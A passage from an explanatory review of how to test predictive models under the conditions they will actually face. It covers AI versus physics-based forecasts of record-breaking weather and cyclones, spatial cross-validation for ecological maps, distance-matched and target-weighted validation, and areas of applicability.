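Another kind of model did go beyond its training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested StormGen, which generates artificial storms to supplement short records. Its training excluded the 96 most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each missing storm from its initial rainfall, and many of these fell in the excluded range. It also received a signal to produce an extreme storm, so the test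 shows that it can generate such storms, but not that it would predict when they occur.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) is the largest comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts of records. It defines a record separately for each grid cell and calendar month, using data from 1979–2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, though one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

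Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather centre ECMWF, across all weather. But HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

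Critics replied that the comparison was unfair to the AI models. These models learned to minimise squared error, so each forecast estimates the average outcome. *Beyond the record* (2026) notes that even a perfect forecast of the average will be too low on days chosen because they turned out extreme. Suppose the forecast is 1°C below the record and the outcome varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 1°C. The outcome then averages 1.5°C above the forecast on days that break the record, and 2.4°C above it on days that break the record by at least 1°C. An error that grows with the margin over the record therefore does not prove that a model failed to extrapolate.

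But the criticism does not explain everything. HRES runs a single simulation instead of estimating the average. If its departures from the average were pure chance, it would fall just as far short on record days as a model that estimates the average. Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on days when both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, which avoids selecting days by their outcome. HRES was still more accurate.

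*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer AI systems that produce many possible outcomes, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Both beat the ensemble on heat records in 2022. Three days ahead, their Brier scores were 24% and 21% lower. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but its Brier score was still worse than the AI systems' scores.

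These rankings depend on the data used as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI systems performed clearly better on the operational analysis, while the results on ERA5 were mixed. They also did better against data from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent check, with Brier scores 7% and 10% lower for forecasts three days ahead. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes a common design for tracing such disagreements, which scores every model on the same events from 708 start times.

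Wessel and colleagues studied only one year and one variable, and they do not claim that AI models have no problem with extrapolation. Forecasting a local record often doesn't require extrapolation, since a temperature that is unprecedented for one place in May may be ordinary there in July or common elsewhere. The comparison is good evidence about which system to use for heat forecasts, but removing events from the training data tests more directly whether a model can extrapolate.

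Newer models have also improved at forecasting tropical cyclones, though unevenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. In 2025 FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. It still underestimated peak winds, perhaps partly because ERA5, which it was trained on, also underestimates the winds of strong cyclones.

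*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. Its model, WeatherNext Cyclones, also learned from a dedicated cyclone database and predicted intensity better than a specialised physics-based model. Better examples of strong storms can evidently correct much of the error. Neither study withheld the strong storms from training, so it is unknown whether these models would do better than FourCastNet on a storm stronger than any they had seen.

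## How can a test be matched to the conditions of use?

A test can be harder or easier than the task the model will be used for. If a model will only fill gaps between existing measuring stations, testing it on whole regions left out of training overstates its error. Leaving out scattered stations instead understates the error of a model that will be used in regions with no stations. Researchers who make environmental maps have debated for years which data to leave out, and the resulting methods are also useful to forecasters.

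### Test points beside training points

To map forest biomass (the mass of living trees per hectare), researchers measure it at scattered places and fit a model that relates the measurements to satellite and climate data, which are available everywhere. The model predicts the biomass in every cell of a grid. The map's accuracy is its average error over all the cells, most of which nobody has measured.

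In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) argued that random splits make models of spatial data look better than they are. Nearby places tend to be alike (spatial autocorrelation), and a random split puts most test points near training points. A flexible model can then use climate or elevation as a stand-in for location and reproduce local levels of the outcome that climate and elevation do not cause. They recommended holding out contiguous regions instead, much as blocked cross-validation holds out stretches of time.

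One simulation study fitted models to single landscapes from a set of 100 artificial ones. It defined each model's true error as its average error on the other 99 landscapes. Holding out spatial blocks estimated that error much better than random splits did. But spatial blocks imitate the task of predicting a new landscape, so the result does not show that they are right for filling gaps in the same landscape.

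Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how large the difference can be in practice. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 cells of one square kilometre, then fitted a random forest with 36 inputs from satellites, climate records and terrain maps.

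With ten random folds, the model had an $R^2$ of 0.53 and an RMSE of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. With 44 spatial clusters as folds, the $R^2$ fell to 0.14 and the RMSE rose to 77.5, hardly better than the 82 obtained by predicting the training average everywhere. Ploton and colleagues then tested single cells after removing all training data within a given radius of each one. The $R^2$ was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at 50 km and practically zero beyond 100 km.

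A model that received only the coordinates of each cell did about as well as the original model at every distance. The 36 inputs could also predict a cell's position to within about 25 km. The original model had therefore mostly learned to locate a cell and predict its biomass from nearby training cells. Its errors would have shown no spatial autocorrelation, because the model had fitted the spatial pattern.

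### The case for a probability sample

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied that the right test is a new probability sample of the mapped area. In a probability sample, every cell has a nonzero chance of selection, and the researcher knows that chance for each cell selected. The simplest kind gives all cells the same chance, but researchers can sample some areas more heavily if they give those cells correspondingly less weight in the average.

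Such a sample gives an unbiased estimate of the map's mean squared error and a valid confidence interval, whatever the model. Spatial autocorrelation invalidates neither, because some sampled cells will lie next to training points and others far away, in roughly the same proportions as in the whole map.

Wadoux and colleagues compared cross-validation with testing on a separate probability sample. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error. They drew 500 training cells on a regular grid, at random or in clusters, and repeated each design 500 times. The probability samples gave unbiased error estimates that varied little. Cross-validation with random folds was nearly unbiased for the regular and random designs but underestimated the error for the clustered one. Both spatial cross-validation methods overestimated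 the error, and the one that removed all training data near the test point did so severely in every design.

The distances explain much of this. The area measures 928 by 1,642 km, so with 500 randomly placed training points, an average cell is roughly 28 km from the nearest one. The spatial tests followed Ploton and colleagues' procedure and removed training data within 350 km, so they measured how well the model predicts cells very far from any training point. This map had almost no such cells.

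The two sides' results are compatible. Both found random splits too optimistic when the training data are clustered, and Roberts and colleagues had themselves warned that large blocks can force a model to extrapolate when its users only need interpolation. Ploton and colleagues' data lay in dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, so an $R^2$ of 0.53 described only the cells near the clusters. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) also point out, in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, that a single accuracy figure for a global map is a poor guide to any one region, since an average can hide where the map fails.

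Wadoux and colleagues are right that a probability sample is the best test of a finished map, but researchers often cannot get one. Meyer and Pebesma find it hard to imagine randomly sampling the whole globe when someone must visit each site to count worms or collect soil. The global databases instead combine existing measurements, which are concentrated in Europe and North America.

The right split depends on how the model will be used, even when the data stay the same. Roberts and colleagues modelled where 43 elk in Alberta choose to go. The model looked excellent on randomly held-out positions, which is the relevant test for predicting the movements of those 43 elk. It looked clearly worse on held-out animals, which is the test that matters for predicting where other elk will go.

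The split can also change which model looks best. Ben-David (2026), in *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response*, modelled the share of households in each of 71,076 small areas, called tracts, that did not post back their 2010 US census forms. The model that best fit the full data, after a penalty for extra coefficients, was the weakest of the leading candidates when the test held out whole regions. Ben-David treats held-out regions as a stand-in for places without data, but census planners need predictions for a later census in tracts that mostly already have a record. A test on a later census would therefore match their use more closely than either kind of split.

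### Matching the distances

If no probability sample is available, the analyst can choose folds so that test points are about as far from the training data as the prediction locations are. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024) developed k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching for this purpose in *kNNDM CV*.

1. For every place to be predicted, measure the distance to the nearest training point. Let $G_{\text{use}}(r)$ be the share of these distances that are no greater than $r$.
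2. Measure the distance from each training point to its nearest neighbour in the training data. If these distances are not significantly shorter than those in step 1, the training points are not clustered, and ordinary random folds will do.
3. If they are clustered, group the training points by their coordinates. Try many numbers of groups, from the number of folds, $k$, up to the number of training points.
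4. For each grouping, merge the groups into $k$ folds, placing neighbouring groups in different folds.
5. For each set of folds, measure the distance from every point to the nearest point in another fold. Let $G_{\text{test}}(r)$ be the share of these distances that are no greater than $r$.
6. Choose the folds with the smallest mismatch, $W$, and run the cross-validation with them. Calculate the error from all the predictions together, because the folds can differ in size.

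The mismatch is the area between the two curves:

$$W=\int_0^\infty\big|G_{\text{test}}(r)-G_{\text{use}}(r)\big|\,dr$$

If there are as many test points as places to predict, $W$ can easily be calculated by hand by sorting both sets of distances, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. For example, a model might have to predict four places that are 2, 5, 10 and 20 km from the nearest training point.

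| Folds | Distances in the test (km) | $W$ (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 7.75 |
| Many small groups | 2, 4, 9, 17 | 1.25 |
| Two large blocks | 15, 20, 25, 30 | 13.25 |

Random folds would make the test too easy and large blocks would make it too hard. The method would choose the small groups.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested matched folds on an artificial variable for the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points in five patterns from regular to strongly clustered. The matched folds gave reasonably reliable estimates of accuracy for all five patterns. Estimates were generally worse when $W$ was larger, and $W$ accounted for at least 60% of the variation in how far they were from the true accuracy. In a second simulation, of biomass across Europe, $W$ accounted for only 28%, and even the matched folds gave estimates that were too optimistic for strongly clustered data.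 Over a whole continent, places at the same distance from the training data can differ much more in climate and vegetation.

The closest match does not always give the most accurate error estimate. For strongly clustered data, using two folds gave the smallest $W$ but overestimated the error, because each model was trained on only about half the data. Four or six folds gave more accurate estimates.

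Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, extended Wadoux and colleagues' Amazon experiment to the range between interpolation and extrapolation. They tested four sampling designs 100 times each, with training points spread at random, spread unevenly so that some areas had none, grouped in clusters, or all in a different region from the one to be predicted. Matched folds estimated the error reliably in the first three designs but underestimated it in the fourth, which required full extrapolation.

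Meyer and Pebesma explained why it is difficult to test predictions for a region far from clustered training data. If all the data come from one cluster, no split can place test points as far from the training points as the new region is. With three clusters, the analyst can test predictions from one cluster to another, but three clusters provide very little evidence about how much distant places differ, however many points each contains. The new region can also have soils or climates absent from the training data.

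The method also requires the analyst to know in advance where the model will be applied. If users later apply it to a different area, the analyst has to choose new folds and repeat the test.

### Weighting the test cases

Another approach keeps the test cases as they are and changes how much each one counts. Suppose a model's average error is 1 in lowland and 4 in upland. If 90% of the test cases are in lowland, the ordinary average is

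$$0.9\times1+0.1\times4=1.3$$

If the area to be mapped is half lowland and half upland, the expected error there is

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times4=2.5$$

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, generalise this calculation in a method they call target-weighted cross-validation. They describe each prediction by its inputs and its distance from the training data, and sort these descriptions into classes. Let $g_i$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which classes test case $i$ belongs to, and let $m$ be the list of the shares of those classes in the target area. The estimated error is a weighted average of the losses $L_i$:

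$$\hat R=\sum_i w_iL_i\qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i w_i\,g_i=m\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i w_i=1$$

In the example, with 90 lowland and 10 upland cases, each lowland case gets a weight of 0.5/90 and each upland case 0.5/10, nine times as much. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the ten upland cases. A common measure of the effective sample size is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is 36 here, compared with 100 if all cases had equal weight.

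The weights match the share of each class separately, so the mix of class combinations can still be wrong. Suppose half of the target area is upland far from any training data and the other half is lowland close to training data. If the test contains only nearby upland and remote lowland, the weights can match the shares for both terrain and distance even though the test includes no remote upland.

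Brenning and Suesse reduce this problem by creating a wide variety of test cases. They hold out one point at a time and remove the training data around it within a radius that varies from case to case, so they test each kind of environment at both short and long distances from the training data.

They compared the methods in simulations with 200 training points, placed at random, in clusters, or mostly towards one end of an environmental gradient along which the noise also changed. Distance matching corrected the bias for the clustered points but not for those concentrated at one end of the gradient, where the test cases came from the wrong environments as well as the wrong distances. With the varied test cases, target weighting was nearly unbiased for all three designs, as was an older kind of weighting that estimates how much more common each kind of case is in the target area than in the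 test.

Brenning and Suesse also applied the method to nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, in Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities because it varies more there. The weighted estimates of RMSE were typically 15–35% lower than the other estimates, because most of Germany is rural.

Ordinary cross-validation therefore seems to have overestimated the prediction error here, whereas random splits underestimated it in the African forests. But the weighted estimates depend mainly on a few rural stations, with an effective sample size of only 63. Brenning and Suesse had no probability sample of the country to check these estimates against, so the simulations are stronger evidence for the method.

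Weighting cannot help with a land type that is missing from the test data. If a fifth of the target area is wetland and no test case is, no weights can give wetland its share, because there are no wetland cases to weight. The analyst can report the error for the other four-fifths, but must say that wetland is excluded, because the error there could be any size.

The method also fails under conditional shift. In the earlier electricity demand example, weighting for the higher share of hot days would correctly raise the estimated error from 2.8 to 4.0, but it would miss the further rise to 5.5 after households bought air conditioners.

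Standard corrections for covariate shift treat the test locations and the places to be predicted as random draws from two distributions. Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, object that in mapping both are usually fixed, for example on a grid. They propose that a validation method should at least become arbitrarily accurate as the test locations become arbitrarily dense. They show that ordinary validation and covariate-shift corrections can both fail this check, and they adapt the corrections into a method that passes it. The check assumes unlimited data, so passing it does not guarantee a good estimate from 63 effective cases.

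### The area of applicability

Sometimes the most useful result of a test is a map of where its score applies. In 2021, Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed mapping the area of applicability, the set of places whose inputs are similar enough to the training data for the cross-validation error to be a reasonable guide.

The method first puts the inputs on a common scale and gives more weight to those that matter most to the model. It then calculates a dissimilarity index for each place $x$:

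$$D(x)=\frac{\text{distance from }x\text{ to the nearest training case}}{\text{average distance between training cases}}$$

"Distance" here means difference in the inputs, so two mountain valleys on different continents can be close together. To set the threshold, the analyst calculates the index for every test case in the cross-validation, using only the training cases from the other folds, and takes the largest value after excluding outliers. Any place with a higher index lies outside the area of applicability.

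The choice of folds therefore affects both the error and the area to which it applies. Suppose the index reaches 0.2 in a test with random folds and 0.6 in a test with spatial blocks. A place with an index of 0.4 is then inside the area only for the test with blocks. The blocks give a higher error than the random folds, but it applies to a larger area. In the Amazon simulation by Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, cross-validation estimates were closer to the true error when both the estimates and the true error covered only the area of applicability.

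Meyer and Pebesma want global maps to grey out the places beyond the threshold, because errors can otherwise spread from one map to the next. They give the example of global soil maps made with modelled climate maps as inputs. Other researchers then used the soil maps to make further maps, without knowing where the predictions were unreliable.

Predictions inside the area can still have large errors. In the earlier river-flow example, the year with 1,100 mm of rain would count as inside the area because it was no further beyond its training data than the previous test years were beyond theirs. Yet the constant-share method's error jumped from 0 to 80 mm that year. The index also doesn't account for inputs that the model lacks, and it cannot detect a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs.

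Software has made these choices easier to compare. Valavi's *Package 'blockCV'* documents an R tool that offers distance matching as well as spatial blocks and buffers, and can check how much the test conditions differ from those in the training data.

### Matching a forecast test to its use

Forecasters cannot draw a random sample of days from next year, but they can match many other conditions of use. One is the forecast horizon, the time between the latest data the model has used and the outcome it predicts. This is the closest equivalent in forecasting to distance on a map, and Brenning and Suesse suggest it as one of the features to weight by.

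Suppose a chain of shops orders stock four weeks ahead and its sales figures arrive a week late. It gives its model new sales figures every week but refits the model only at the start of January and July. Most of its orders are for October to December, and a fifth of its sales come from newly opened shops. The table shows a test that matches these conditions.

| Condition of use | Choice in the test |
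|---|---|
| Orders four weeks ahead, data one week late | A horizon of five weeks, so a gap of four weeks between the last data used and the week predicted |
| Refitting in January and July, weekly updates | Refitting at the same two dates in each test year, with only updates in between |
| Most orders for October to December | Origins about five weeks before those weeks, in as many years as possible |
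| A fifth of sales from new shops | Some shops left out of the training data, with a weight of one-fifth |

Each of these choices can change the result considerably. If weekly changes in sales are independent and the forecast repeats the last value, the RMSE at five weeks is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times the RMSE at one week. A test with a one-week horizon and no gap would therefore measure less than half the error that matters for the orders.

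The chain uses the model it fitted in July for its October to December orders, when the model is about two to five months old. The model's age may matter little if demand is as stable as in Zanotti's retail data, but the chain can find out only by testing its own schedule.

Test results can be combined by weighting each error by the share of forecasts it represents. If 80% of forecasts will be for shops in the training data and 20% for new shops, and the average error is 5% of sales at shops in the training data and 15% at shops left out of it, the matched estimate is $0.8\times5+0.2\times15=7\%$. A rolling-origin evaluation that trained and tested on the same shops would give 5%.

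The chain knows when it will order and roughly how many shops it will open. In other cases the future mix of conditions is uncertain, which Brenning and Suesse acknowledge as a limitation for forecasting. For example, an electricity company may not know how many hot days to expect over the next decade, but it can report the errors on mild and hot days separately and combine them for several plausible mixes.

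The weights can only be applied to conditions that some past origin covers. A retailer at the end of 2019 had no past origin that covered a pandemic, so weighting could not have shown how well its model would forecast during one.
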